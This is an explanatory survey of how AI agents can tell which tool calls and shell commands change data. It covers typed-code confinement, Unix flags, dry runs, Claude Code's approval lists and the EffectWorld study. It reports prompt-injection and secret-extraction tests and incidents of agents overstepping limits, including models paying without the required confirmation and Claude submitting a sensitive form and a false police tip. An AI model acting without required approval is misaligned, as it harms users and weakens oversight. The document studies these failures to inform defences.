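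An agent outside the blockchain usually learns of these labels from the `stateMutability` field in a contract's interface description. The developer publishes this description separately from the compiled contract, so a dishonest developer could mark a function that moves money as `view`. The agent can protect itself by using `eth_call`, a method on Ethereum nodes that runs a function and discards any changes. A false label can then at worst produce a misleading answer. If the agent sends a transaction instead, the changes are kept and the label gives no protection.

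### Confining code that agents write

Many agents now write short programs that combine several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. A compiler can check such a program before it runs, but mainstream software for building agents doesn't do this. *ETAS* (2026), which proposes an effect-typed language for agent systems, compares four frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK, and lists no checked limits on effects for any of them.

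*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the agent writes Haskell. The developer specifies an expected type for each request to the model. The model writes a program, and the compiler checks it against that type. Only a program that passes can run. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

The simplest example is a public calculator with the expected type `Int`. If a user asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may write a program that does both. But deleting files requires `IO`, so the program's type is no longer `Int` and the compiler rejects it. ELBA uses the Safe subset of Haskell, so the program can't use `unsafePerformIO` to get around this check.

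Most agents need some effects, so the developer defines a narrower type. In another example, an agent compiles bibliographies that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Its type, `BibIO`, allows three operations: searching DBLP, fetching an entry, and appending an entry to a file. Appending accepts only the kind of value that fetching returns, so the agent can sort and filter entries but can't invent one. If the agent starts another agent, the compiler requires the new one to have the same type or a stricter one.

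Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where attackers had planted instructions in the data. All four models they used ignored every planted instruction even without protection, so the researchers simulated a worse attack, in which any part of the agent that read the attacker's text received it as its only instructions. Each model went through 735 runs:

| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
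|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

With the policy on, no attack succeeded, but the models completed only 40% to 48% of the tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without it. The policy also blocked many legitimate actions. Zhou and colleagues argue that a filter this strict is still useful, because a product could automatically run the programs that pass and refer the rest to a person.

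These results come from both compile-time and run-time checks. The policy in this test tracked where data came from, using an existing library that raises some of its errors only at run time. The types prevented the agent from bypassing the library.

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, uses Scala 3, which companies already use in production, with an experimental feature that tracks capabilities. A capability is a value that grants access to a resource, such as a file or a network connection. Code without that value can't use the resource, and a function's type lists the capabilities it holds. For example, a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes text and may use the file `f`, while a function of type `String -> Unit` can't use any capabilities.

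TACIT wraps secret data in a container that accepts only pure functions. An agent can supply a function that converts the data to capital letters, but the compiler rejects the program if that function also writes to a file. To access files, the agent requests a directory and receives a capability that it loses at the end of a block of code. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same feature of Scala and gives an example in which generated code tried to keep such access by returning a function that still held the capability. The compiler rejected the code before any of it ran.

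As in Haskell, the compiler can guarantee this only if the language has no loopholes. Agents in TACIT must write code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked type conversions and similar features. Library authors can exempt a module by marking it `@assumeSafe`, which is an unchecked claim much like Haskell's "Trustworthy".

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak secrets such as passwords from a software project. Each of two models went through 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 in which a malicious user asked for the secrets, sometimes while posing as an administrator. Neither model leaked anything when the secrets were wrapped. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Ten of the 13 leaks came from the trials with a malicious user. The wrapper made a difference in only a few trials, but it stopped 8 of the 11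 malicious requests to MiniMax, the weaker model.

Writing typed code did little to reduce the agents' performance. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming problems, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The compiler rejected at most 8% of the agents' code in the customer service tests, and the agents usually fixed it in one or two further attempts.

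The safety trials measured leaks but did not measure unwanted changes. A TACIT agent with access to a directory can both read and write there, so the type of its program shows that it uses files but not whether it overwrites one. For the compiler to distinguish reading from writing, a developer would have to define a separate capability for each.

TACIT's guarantee also ends when the agent starts another program. The Scala compiler can't check what an external command does, so TACIT lets the agent run only the commands on an approved list. Odersky and colleagues recommend limiting that list to specific safe commands, such as `git diff`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

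## Unix commands, flags and dry runs

A list of approved commands like TACIT's is only as reliable as its writer's knowledge of what each command does. On Unix-like systems, such as Linux and macOS, commands have no standard label that shows whether they write. Each command is a program that receives a list of words, such as `rm`, `-r` and `drafts`, and interprets them in its own way. The shell, which reads the command line and starts the program, can't distinguish a file to read from a file to overwrite. An agent therefore has to infer side effects from the command's name, flags and manual.

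### What the conventions fix

The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2013) uses a common notation for the arguments of its standard commands, which shows, for example, which flags are optional and which exclude each other. Its guidelines also recommend writing each flag as a hyphen and a single letter, and using `--` to mark where the flags end. These rules help with reading a command line, but they don't define what a letter such as `-n` means.

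The GNU project, which wrote the basic commands on most Linux systems, goes a little further. Its *Standards for Command Line Interfaces* asks programmers to add long names for flags, such as `--verbose`, and to spell them the same way in every program. It also asks every program to support `--help` and `--version`, so these are probably the safest flags to try on an unfamiliar command.

GNU recommends that file names given as ordinary arguments usually be inputs, and that programs take the name of an output file through a flag, preferably `-o` or `--output`. An agent could then identify most output files from the flags. But `cp` and `mv` take their destination as an ordinary argument, and so do some commands that appear only to read files. For example, `cat a.txt b.txt` prints both files, but `uniq a.txt b.txt` overwrites `b.txt` with the contents of `a.txt`, with adjacent repeated lines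 reduced to one copy.

Long option names are clearer than single letters, but GNU doesn't fully fix their meaning either. In GNU's *Table of Long Options*, `--directory` specifies a directory to use in various programs, but in `ls` it means listing directories themselves instead of their contents, and in `rm` and `ln` it affects how the program treats links. Different names can also mean the same thing, as `--dry-run`, `--just-print` and `--recon` do in the build tool `make`.

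Single letters vary much more:

| Flag | Meaning in some programs | Meaning in others |
|---|---|---|
| `-n` | print the steps without running them (`make`) | number the lines (`cat`); sort by numeric value (`sort`); limit the arguments per run (`xargs`) |
| `-f` | force the action (`cp`, `mv`, `rm`) | a file name follows (`tar`, `sed`, `make`); keep showing new lines (`tail`) |
| `-i` | ask first (`cp`, `mv`, `rm`) | ignore upper and lower case (`grep`, `diff`); edit the file in place (`sed`) |
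| `-r` | include everything in subdirectories (`cp`, `rm`) | reverse the order (`ls`, `sort`); append to an archive (`tar`) |
| `-v` | report progress (many programs) | show the lines that don't match (`grep`); set a variable (`gawk`) |

The `-i` row is the most dangerous to guess at. `rm -i` asks before each deletion, while `sed -i` overwrites a file without asking. Even within one program, the same letter can prevent changes in one subcommand but not in another. `git push -n` only reports what Git would send to the server, but `git merge -n` performs the merge without showing a summary of the changes. The Linux Documentation Project's *Standard Command-Line Options* warns that many utilities deviate from the usual meanings and advises checking the manual when in doubt.

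### How a reader becomes a writer

With GNU's versions of these commands, one flag is enough to turn a read into a write:

```sh
sed 's/Smith/Smyth/' guests.txt      # prints the corrected text
sed -i 's/Smith/Smyth/' guests.txt   # overwrites the file

find logs -name '*.old'              # lists the matching files
find logs -name '*.old' -delete      # deletes them

sort guests.txt                      # prints the sorted lines
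sort -o guests.txt guests.txt        # overwrites the file
```

The shell can also write to files on a program's behalf. In `sort guests.txt > guests.txt`, the `>` sends the output to a file. The shell empties that file before `sort` starts, so `sort` has nothing to read and the guest list is lost. An agent wouldn't learn this from the manual for `sort`, because it is the shell that empties the file.

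In practice, people use few flags. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) counted the flags in about 665,000 commands from shell scripts on GitHub. Of these commands, 64.7% had no flags, 29.0% had one, and 5.9% had two. The ten most common commands made up 86% of all uses. An agent that knows a few dozen commands well, including the flags that make them write, could therefore classify most commands in such scripts. Agents may use longer commands than people do, and the count doesn't cover those.

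### The share of commands with side effects

PaSh (Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues, 2020) speeds up shell scripts by splitting a command's input and running several copies of the command at once. This can break commands that have side effects, so the researchers had to sort the standard commands by hand. They classed 105 of the POSIX commands (70.4%) and 61 of those in GNU Coreutils, the GNU project's basic collection (58.6%), as "side-effectful".

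Neither figure measures the share of commands that write, because the class includes commands such as `whoami`, `date` and `uname`, which only report the user's name, the time and the type of system. Vasilakis and colleagues put these commands there because they take no input that PaSh could split. An agent that used 70% as its prior would overestimate how likely a command is to write, although nobody appears to have worked out by how much.

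The format of PaSh's labels is more useful to an agent than the percentages. Each label gives a command a default class and then lists exceptions by flag. For example, `cut` normally handles each line separately, but with `-z` it no longer works on ordinary lines and moves to another class. The class of `xargs` depends on the command it starts. PaSh makes a cautious assumption about any command without a label, but it uses existing labels without checking them. Labeling 47 commands took the researchers three to four hours.

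### Finding out by running commands

Caruca replaces such handwritten labels with tests. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the manual or the `--help` text and lists the command's flags and the type of each argument, such as a path or a whole number.
2. Caruca generates commands with up to four flags and pairs them with different starting states. A path may lead to a file, an empty directory, a directory with something in it, or nothing.
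3. It runs each combination on a disposable layer over the real file system and logs the system calls with which the command reads and writes files.
4. It compares the files before and after, and derives a specification of what the command needs and what it changes.

The last three steps don't use the model. Lamprou and colleagues use the manual for syntax because its descriptions of syntax are usually unambiguous, unlike its descriptions of behavior. Caruca generates 8,749,056 combinations for `rm`. From runs like these, it can infer that `rm` deletes a file but fails on a directory, and that `rm -r` deletes the directory and its contents.

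Four earlier tools, including PaSh, came with handwritten specifications for 60 commands in total. Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of them. The exception was `git`, whose behavior depends on a repository that Caruca can't set up. For PaSh, the comparison covered only the uses that appear in PaSh's own tests, because its handwritten specifications were unreliable for other uses. The result is therefore weaker evidence about unusual flags.

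The model listed the arguments perfectly for 116 of 120 commands. Its mistakes included leaving out three flags of `sort`. None of the three was `-o`, which writes the output to a file, but Caruca would never test such a flag if the model missed it.

Caruca had run only 10% of the commands in the GitHub scripts in exactly the form they take there. The figure rises to 97.8% if commands that differ only in flag order, paths, numbers, text or number of arguments count as the same. Most of the rise comes from ignoring differences in text, which Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for a command like `xargs`, which runs whatever its text names. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which can change what a command does.

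Full exploration is slow. With up to four flags, Caruca finished 80 of the 120 commands within an hour, but 24 would take more than a day. With up to two flags, it could finish 103 within an hour. An agent that needs only one command could use a targeted mode that tests just that command.

Lamprou and colleagues also found errors in PaSh's labels. They class `cp` as pure, where PaSh had it as side-effectful, and `ps` as side-effectful, where PaSh had it as free of side effects. Both corrections look backwards to an agent, because `cp` can overwrite a file while `ps` only lists running programs. The corrected labels make sense for splitting up scripts, where a destination named on the command line is an ordinary output and the list of running programs is a hidden input. But an agent that took "pure" to mean read-only would copy over an existing file without asking, and ask before listing programs.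 It should instead use Caruca's before-and-after specification, which records the changed files.

Caruca can test a local command on a disposable copy of the files, whereas CRUDinfer can identify a deletion in a web API only by deleting something there. But Caruca logs only calls that concern files, so its specification for a command that sends an email would omit the email. The paper describes isolation for files, users and processes but doesn't mention the network, so the test might actually send the email.

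### What a dry run promises

Many commands that make changes have a dry-run mode, which shows what the command would do without doing it. A dry-run option in a command's manual is evidence that the command can make changes, since a program that only reads has little use for one.

No standard requires programs to offer a dry run or defines what one must leave unchanged. GNU's table lists `--dry-run` only for `make`, and even `make --dry-run` still runs any line the developer has marked with a plus sign. An agent should check the manual for the flag before using it. Most programs stop with an error when given an unsupported flag, but a badly written one could ignore the flag and carry out the action.

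### Client and server in kubectl

Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, has two kinds of dry run that differ in what they check. Its command-line tool, `kubectl`, sends the server descriptions of the objects that should exist, such as a website with three running copies. According to Kubernetes' reference for `kubectl apply`, the flag takes three values:

| Value | What happens |
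|---|---|
| `--dry-run=client` | `kubectl` prints the object it would send, and doesn't send it |
| `--dry-run=server` | `kubectl` sends the request, and the server processes it without storing the result |
| `--dry-run=none` (the default) | the server makes the change |

A client-side dry run mostly shows the agent its own request. According to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server also fills in default values, checks the object, merges it with the existing one, and passes it to admission controllers, which can reject or alter it. A client-side dry run can therefore show no errors for a request the server would refuse, or show values different from those the server would store.

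The server-side dry run includes all these steps and is guaranteed not to store the object. `kubectl diff` uses it to show only how the resulting object would differ from the current one, which makes an unexpected change easier to spot.

Some admission controllers are separate programs called webhooks, which could have side effects. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the server rejects a dry run with error 400 if it would involve a webhook that hasn't declared support for dry runs. This is safer than assuming support, but it relies on the webhook's developer to declare support accurately. If the declaration is false, the webhook may change something elsewhere during a dry run, even though the server doesn't store the object.

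Even a server dry run covers only the request. In a real run, other parts of Kubernetes react to the stored object, for example by starting programs. According to the documentation for Knative, a Kubernetes add-on, a dry run doesn't trigger these parts or contact external systems. A dry run of a deletion probably won't list the object's dependents, because by default Kubernetes deletes them in the background after the object itself.

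For years, `--dry-run` was an on-off flag that selected the client version. The developers found that the server version often did what people expected of the flag, but its separate name was too hard to find. In version 1.18 they began replacing the on-off form with the named values. An agent that has learned from older examples may still write `--dry-run` alone and assume the server has checked the request.

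### Why a Terraform plan can differ from the result

HashiCorp's Terraform tool creates and changes cloud servers, databases and similar resources to match a description in text files, so applying the same files twice should normally change nothing the second time. Its dry run, `terraform plan`, reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the description, and lists the changes that would make them match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*.

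Such a plan is only sure to be accurate when Terraform makes it. Suppose an agent working for the hotel runs `terraform plan` on Monday and reports that it would add one server. On Tuesday a colleague opens a port in the firewall by hand to fix an urgent problem. On Wednesday the agent runs `terraform apply`. By default, this command makes a new plan, which may include closing the port because the text files don't include it. Terraform shows the new plan and asks for approval, but if the agent has turned off the approval step, nobody sees the firewall change before it happens.

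The agent can avoid this by saving the plan with `-out=FILE` and applying that file. Terraform then performs only the changes listed in the plan, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. But their consequences can still change before the agent applies the plan. If the plan deletes a database, for example, Terraform will also delete any bookings a colleague has added since the plan was saved.

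Terraform's `-refresh=false` flag makes planning faster by skipping the check of existing resources, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. The `-detailed-exitcode` flag makes `terraform plan` return 0 if there is nothing to change, 1 if an error occurred and 2 if there are changes. A client could use this code to let an agent continue only when the plan is empty.

Saving a plan has a side effect, because it creates a file that stores any passwords in the configuration as readable text. An agent that saves a plan in a shared folder could expose those passwords without changing the infrastructure.

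### PowerShell's stricter convention

PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, standardizes much of what Unix leaves open. Its commands, called cmdlets, have names made of a verb and a noun, such as `Get-ChildItem`. Microsoft's *Approved verbs for Windows PowerShell commands* tells developers to choose the verb from a fixed list and avoid synonyms. `Get` retrieves a resource and `Set` changes one. A cmdlet that deletes something should use `Remove`, not `Delete` or `Eliminate`. This gives an agent fewer words to learn and more reason to trust them, but PowerShell doesn't check that a `Get` cmdlet only reads. It also runs commands with unapproved verbs, and its only response is a warning when someone imports a module that contains them.

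PowerShell also has one standard dry-run flag, `-WhatIf`. For example, `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` prints a line for each file it would delete and deletes none. A related flag, `-Confirm`, prompts the user before each change. Setting the variable `$WhatIfPreference` to true turns on `-WhatIf` in a session for every command that supports it.

Whether `-WhatIf` works depends on the author of each command. Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, explains that the author has to do two things. The first is to declare `SupportsShouldProcess`, which adds both flags automatically. The second is to put each change behind a call to `ShouldProcess`, as in this invented function:

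```powershell
function Remove-OldBookings {
    [CmdletBinding(SupportsShouldProcess)]
    param($Folder)

    foreach ($file in Get-ChildItem $Folder) {
        if ($PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess($file.Name, 'Delete')) {
            $file.Delete()
        }
    }
}
```

With `-WhatIf`, `ShouldProcess` prints a description of the change and returns false, so the function skips the deletion. If the author leaves out the `if` line, the function still accepts `-WhatIf` but deletes the files. PowerShell doesn't detect the omission. *Implementing ShouldProcess For Your Functions* (vexx32, 2018) lists it among common mistakes and suggests that some authors copy the declaration without understanding it. However, leaving out the line is often legitimate when a function only calls other cmdlets that support `-WhatIf`, because the setting passes on to them.

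Marquette warns that the `-WhatIf` setting gets lost when a function in one script module (a file of PowerShell code) calls a function in another. Two modules can each handle `-WhatIf` correctly and still make real changes when one uses the other. He advises module authors to test whether the setting carries over, or to assume it doesn't and pass it explicitly. An agent usually can't see which modules a command calls, so it can't rule out this problem from the documentation.

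The author also sets a field called `ConfirmImpact`, which rates how serious the command is. PowerShell asks the user to confirm a change if the rating is at or above the user's threshold, `$ConfirmPreference`. The default rating is Medium and the default threshold is High, so most commands run without a prompt. Marquette recommends High for functions that should always ask and Medium for other destructive ones, so a destructive command that follows this advice may run without a prompt. An agent shouldn't take the lack of a prompt as a sign that the command is harmless. vexx32 counts misjudged ratings as another common mistake.

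Despite these gaps, `-WhatIf` is better evidence than `--dry-run` on an unfamiliar Unix command, because it has the same name and meaning everywhere and PowerShell supplies part of the code. The flag also indicates that a cmdlet makes changes, since Microsoft's *Cmdlet.ShouldProcess Method* calls for it in cmdlets that do. A cmdlet without the flag may still make changes, because its developer may have left it out.

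### How a coding agent decides what to run

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only and normally runs without asking for permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, the list includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and read-only forms of `git`. Claude Code applies the rules, and the model can't change them. Prompt instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows.

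Like PaSh's labels, the list makes exceptions for flags. In Manual mode, in which the user approves actions, it gives results like these:

| Command | Does Claude Code ask? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `ls *.ts` | no | all flags of `ls` only read |
| `cd packages/api && ls` | no | both parts are read-only |
| `find build -type f -delete` | yes | the flag deletes files |
| `ls > out.txt` | depends on the user's file rules | the shell writes to a file |
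| `npm test` | yes, until the user saves a rule | the command isn't on the list |

When a command has several parts, each must qualify on its own. Claude Code also asks for approval before the agent moves to another directory and runs `git` there. Both parts can be harmless, but a repository can contain programs that `git` starts automatically. A command's effects can therefore depend on where it runs as well as on its text.

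Claude Code also asks for permission when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. PaSh takes the same cautious approach to commands without a label. This approach seems right for an agent, because there is little evidence that a hard-to-parse command is read-only.

Lists of read-only commands have had to be corrected after release. Anthropic states that a rule about a program's command text is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox where a restriction must hold.

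In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Another mode skips the prompts altogether, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines where the agent can't do damage.

For commands outside the list, users can write their own rules or save one by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. In these rules, `*` stands for any text. If the hotel had a command-line tool called `bookings`, the rule `Bash(bookings list *)` would let the agent look up reservations without asking. The broader rule `Bash(bookings *)` would also allow `bookings purge`. Claude Code has no information about what either subcommand does, so the user has to find out before saving the rule.

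## Whether models act on declared effects

In Claude Code, the client decides which commands need approval, so a deletion triggers a prompt even if the model hasn't noticed the flag that causes it. Most open-source clients have no approval step by default, so in those clients a declaration helps only if the model sees and acts on it.

A model may never see a tool's declared effects. In Kovalenko and Redchych's first experiments, the model received each tool's name, description and parameters, but nothing about its effects. They note that annotations like those in MCP often don't reach the model either.

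A model can partly make up for this, because names and descriptions reveal a lot about what an operation does. The language model used as CRUDinfer's baseline labeled most operations correctly from their descriptions. But labeling an operation on request is easier than stopping mid-task because the next call is a deletion.

### EffectWorld and its checker

EffectWorld, which Kovalenko and Redchych introduced in October 2026, tests whether models stop. It simulates an office assistant with 18 tools, which they used for training, and an online shop with 17 tools, which they used only for testing. The shop's tools share no names, arguments or types of record with the office tools. Every tool has one of four declared effects:

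| Effect | Office example | Shop example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | get the current date | estimate a delivery | skip the call if it already knows the answer |
| Read | find events | search products | avoid repeating it unless something has changed |
| Write | create an event | add to the cart | first read what it is about to change |
| Destructive | send an email | place an order, which pays for it | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

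By default, the model's input includes none of these labels. Its instructions give the policy in words, including a rule that it must confirm before any irreversible action, and the model has to infer which tools that rule covers.

A checker uses the labels afterwards. It takes the calls from a finished conversation, runs them again on a fresh copy of the starting data, and reports a violation in three cases:

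- The model made a destructive call without a proposal that the user had confirmed.
- It repeated a write that isn't idempotent.
- It changed something it hadn't read first.

For the last of these, each tool also lists the resources it reads and writes. `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning all events.

The checker can judge the conversation without a person or second model, but it relies entirely on the declarations. If someone had labeled refunds as reads, it would never report an unconfirmed refund. The user is also a script that confirms every proposal it recognizes, even one to act on the wrong record. The count of unconfirmed calls therefore measures whether the model requested confirmation, not whether it proposed the right action.

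### From the office to the shop

Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 6,000 correct office conversations and 15,000 public examples of tool use. The model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on new office tasks of the same kinds, and from 52% to about 82% on a harder set that included unfamiliar kinds of request and irrelevant tools.

In the office, training also taught the model when to ask for confirmation. The untrained model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, while the trained model made almost none. The trained model also made fewer unnecessary requests for confirmation. When users asked it to cancel an event and said there was no need to ask, it succeeded every time, compared with 32% of the time for the untrained model.

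In the shop, training raised the model's task completion from 74% to 83%, but its unconfirmed destructive calls also rose, from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. That rate is low only because many of the tasks are lookups or cart changes, which need no confirmation. In the 28 tasks that called for a purchase, the trained versions of the model paid without asking for confirmation in 13 to 19. In one logged conversation, the model made a confirmed purchase, then placed the order twice more after the user complained about the wording of its reply.

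The trained versions of the model also stopped reading data before changing it. Changing a delivery address correctly required reading the order first, and the trained versions succeeded between 38% and 45% of the time, compared with 88% for the untrained model.

The trained model had enough information to know when to ask. With the same instructions and tool descriptions, the untrained model asked before most payments. Training had made the model less likely to ask about an action it recognized as serious.

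In the office, the untrained model asked before two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email, perhaps because it didn't count a sent email as irreversible. An explicit label could be most useful for email, though MCP's `destructiveHint` may not cover it.

Three other small models followed the same pattern. Qwen3-1.7B, Phi-4-mini and Falcon3-3B made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop before training, and 45, 6 and 39 after it. These increases are weaker evidence than they appear, because the models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks before training, and a model that seldom reaches the checkout has few chances to pay without asking. Qwen3-4B is the better test because it could already use the shop before training.

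### Did the habit attach to names?

Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to ask for confirmation when it saw the names of the office tools. If so, the habit would not carry over to a shop where those names don't appear.

If they are right, showing the model each tool's effect and varying the tool names during training should help. They made both changes in one new version, writing each tool's effect and idempotence into its description and replacing the tool names in a third of the office examples with one of two sets of synonyms. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19. Purchases made after a confirmation rose from 9 to 14 of the 28 purchase tasks (32% to 50%).

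The improvement may be due to chance. The 95% interval for the change in violations per task runs from a fall of 0.062 to a rise of 0.002, so it just includes zero, and it accounts only for variation in the choice of tasks. Repeating the training with a different random seed can matter far more. With another training method, the model made 16 unconfirmed calls under one seed and 53 under another.

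The increase over the untrained model is on firmer ground, even though each version trained only on correct examples had a single seed. All five of those versions made more unconfirmed calls than the untrained model's 7. The table shows four of them, together with a version that had further training on pairs of good and bad actions:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
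|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 7 |
| Trained on office and public examples | 83% | 24 |
| The same, with effects shown and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| The same, with examples of declining when a tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
| The same, with examples of declining when the offered tool doesn't fit | 74% | 64 |
| Further trained to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67% | 5 |

Examples of declining when the offered tool doesn't fit were meant to teach the model restraint, but they made it less likely to ask for confirmation. After training on them, its success at refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%, because it refunded them without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the examples taught the model to choose more clearly between calling a tool and declining, at the expense of asking first. The version in the last row was the most careful but completed the fewest tasks.

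The researchers showed the effects and changed the names together, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped, if either did. It also doesn't establish that names were the cause, because the shop differed from the office in its descriptions, arguments and kinds of request too, and the habit could have depended on any of these. To find out, they propose renaming every tool in every example or adding a third set of tools. A simpler experiment, which they didn't run, would be to give the untrained model the declarations and see whether it asks more often. That would directly test whether a model acts on a declaration without special training.

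The naming explanation has some independent support. Kovalenko and Redchych report that Lin and colleagues (2025), who developed the function-calling model Hammer for users' own devices, found that models overfit to the naming conventions in their training data. Lin and colleagues responded by masking function names during training, which presumably forces the model to rely on the descriptions. But their finding is about calling functions correctly, and it doesn't show that masking names would teach a model to ask before making a payment.

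Describing tools more formally may not help small models choose better actions either. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a half-billion-parameter model the same facts about its tools either as prose or as a formal schema. With the schema, the model made fewer malformed calls but no fewer valid calls that were unsuitable for the task. It completed none of the tasks under any condition, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that can complete them.

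### Larger models

The models in those experiments have at most 4 billion parameters, and the loss of confirmation in EffectWorld came from narrow training on one set of tools. These results don't justify expecting the same loss in a frontier model, which has had much broader training.

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang tested three much more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. He kept the task, the service, the starting data and the fault the same, and changed only the interface through which the model worked. Two of the comparisons concern side effects, with 72 matched pairs of runs in each:

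- The service carried out a write, but its reply got lost. An "effect-aware" interface cut duplicate effects by 57 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 38 to 76.
- The data or the agent's permissions changed after the agent had made its plan. A stronger version of the interface cut unsafe writes by 50 points, with an interval of 31 to 68.

These effects are large, but the better interface could also make a retry idempotent and refuse a write based on outdated data. A model could ignore the descriptions of side effects and still cause less damage. Wang also introduced the faults deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often such damage occurs in ordinary use.

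Wang gives a formal condition under which better reasoning can't guarantee a safe choice. Let O(h) be what the agent sees after a history h, and S(h) the set of next actions that would be safe. The agent is in trouble if two histories h and h′ look the same but have no safe action in common:

O(h) = O(h′) and S(h) ∩ S(h′) = ∅

An unfamiliar tool called `syncBookings` might either read bookings or delete them. A true declaration of its effects lets the agent distinguish the two cases. If the agent can ask the user before calling the tool, it also has an action that is safe in both cases, though it will sometimes ask when the call would have been harmless.

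Li's experiment with repeated writes comes closer to testing whether current models act on a statement without enforcement. Idempotency keys reduced duplicate writes, but a written warning did not. This suggests that much of the improvement in Wang's tests came from what the interface enforced. However, a declaration should matter more when a tool's name and description are vague, and neither experiment focused on such tools.

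How much an interface helps also depends on the model. The reduction in duplicates was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two. In another of Wang's tests, the service sometimes reported the wrong outcome, and one version of the interface let the agent check what had happened. That version reduced false claims about the outcome by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT, which was already cautious enough in its reports to avoid them. A model that already asks before every payment would likewise gain nothing from a label marking payments as serious.

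Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a benchmark with simulated mail, calendar and document services, in which agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. That range doesn't show whether better declarations would have prevented any of those actions.

### The form that Claude should not have sent

The same question arises in a case involving real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have" among Claude's actions. The company called the impact minimal and did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request. It also gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) describes forms that Claude sent to an unnamed government website "instead of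 stopping before submission".

The agent may have had no sign that submitting the form would change data. An agent working through a browser sees a page and its buttons, but may not see that the form uses POST. If the last button says "Continue", the agent could take it for a way to reach the next page.

Anderson's wording suggests the opposite. If Claude was supposed to stop before submission, someone had probably told it to fill in the form but not submit it. In that case, something outweighed the instruction, such as a trained habit of finishing tasks.

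Claude may instead have recognized the submission as a write but misjudged where it would go. A model under evaluation might assume that a website is a test copy, as the PocketOS agent assumed that its deletion would affect only staging. The published details don't show which of these happened.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anderson treats as a separate incident, is a little clearer. A tip form exists to send something to the police, so it was already clear from the page that submitting the form was a write, and labeling it as one would have added almost nothing.

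Anthropic could test the explanations by running the same task on a copy of the site, first with the original button and again with one that reads "Send to the agency". If Claude stops only at the second button, the original didn't make its effect clear enough, and clearer declarations would help. If Claude submits the form both times, it either gave the label too little weight or believed the site wasn't real. A better label wouldn't fix either problem, so the client would have to hold the submission until a person approves it.

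## When a declaration is enough to act without asking

A person's approval makes a risky call safer, but an agent that asks before every call saves its user little work. The agent should act without asking when the loss it can expect is smaller than the cost of a question:

p × L < c

Here p is the chance that the call makes an unwanted change, L is the harm that change would do, and c is the burden of asking, mostly the user's time and attention. At most 6% of the GET operations that Pasqua and colleagues examined write data. If an agent sets p at 6%, it should ask when L exceeds c/0.06, or about 17c.

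*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves an equivalent rule. An agent that knows its own accuracy minimizes expected cost by handing a decision to a person whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. When L is 17 times c, that threshold is 94%.

### A cheap call and a costly one

Suppose each question to the hotel's receptionist costs 50 cents of working time. The agent is about to list today's arrivals with a GET. If the call has an unwanted effect, it will probably be something like marking new bookings as read, which takes $5 worth of time to fix. The expected loss is 0.06 × $5, or 30 cents, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should go ahead.

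Now suppose the agent is considering `GET /bookings/sync`, whose description is vague. If this call deletes bookings, the hotel loses $20,000. The expected loss is $1,200, so the agent should ask. Acting without asking would make sense only if p were below 0.50/20,000, or 1 in 40,000.

Counting violations in existing software can hardly establish such a low rate. If someone checks n operations and finds no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Reaching 1 in 40,000 would take 120,000 GET operations without a violation. The CRUDinfer benchmark has about 200, so even a perfect record there would only have put the rate below 1.5%. A declaration can therefore be enough by itself when a mistake would do little harm, but when a mistake could do serious harm, the agent needs to ask first or the declaration needs to be enforced.

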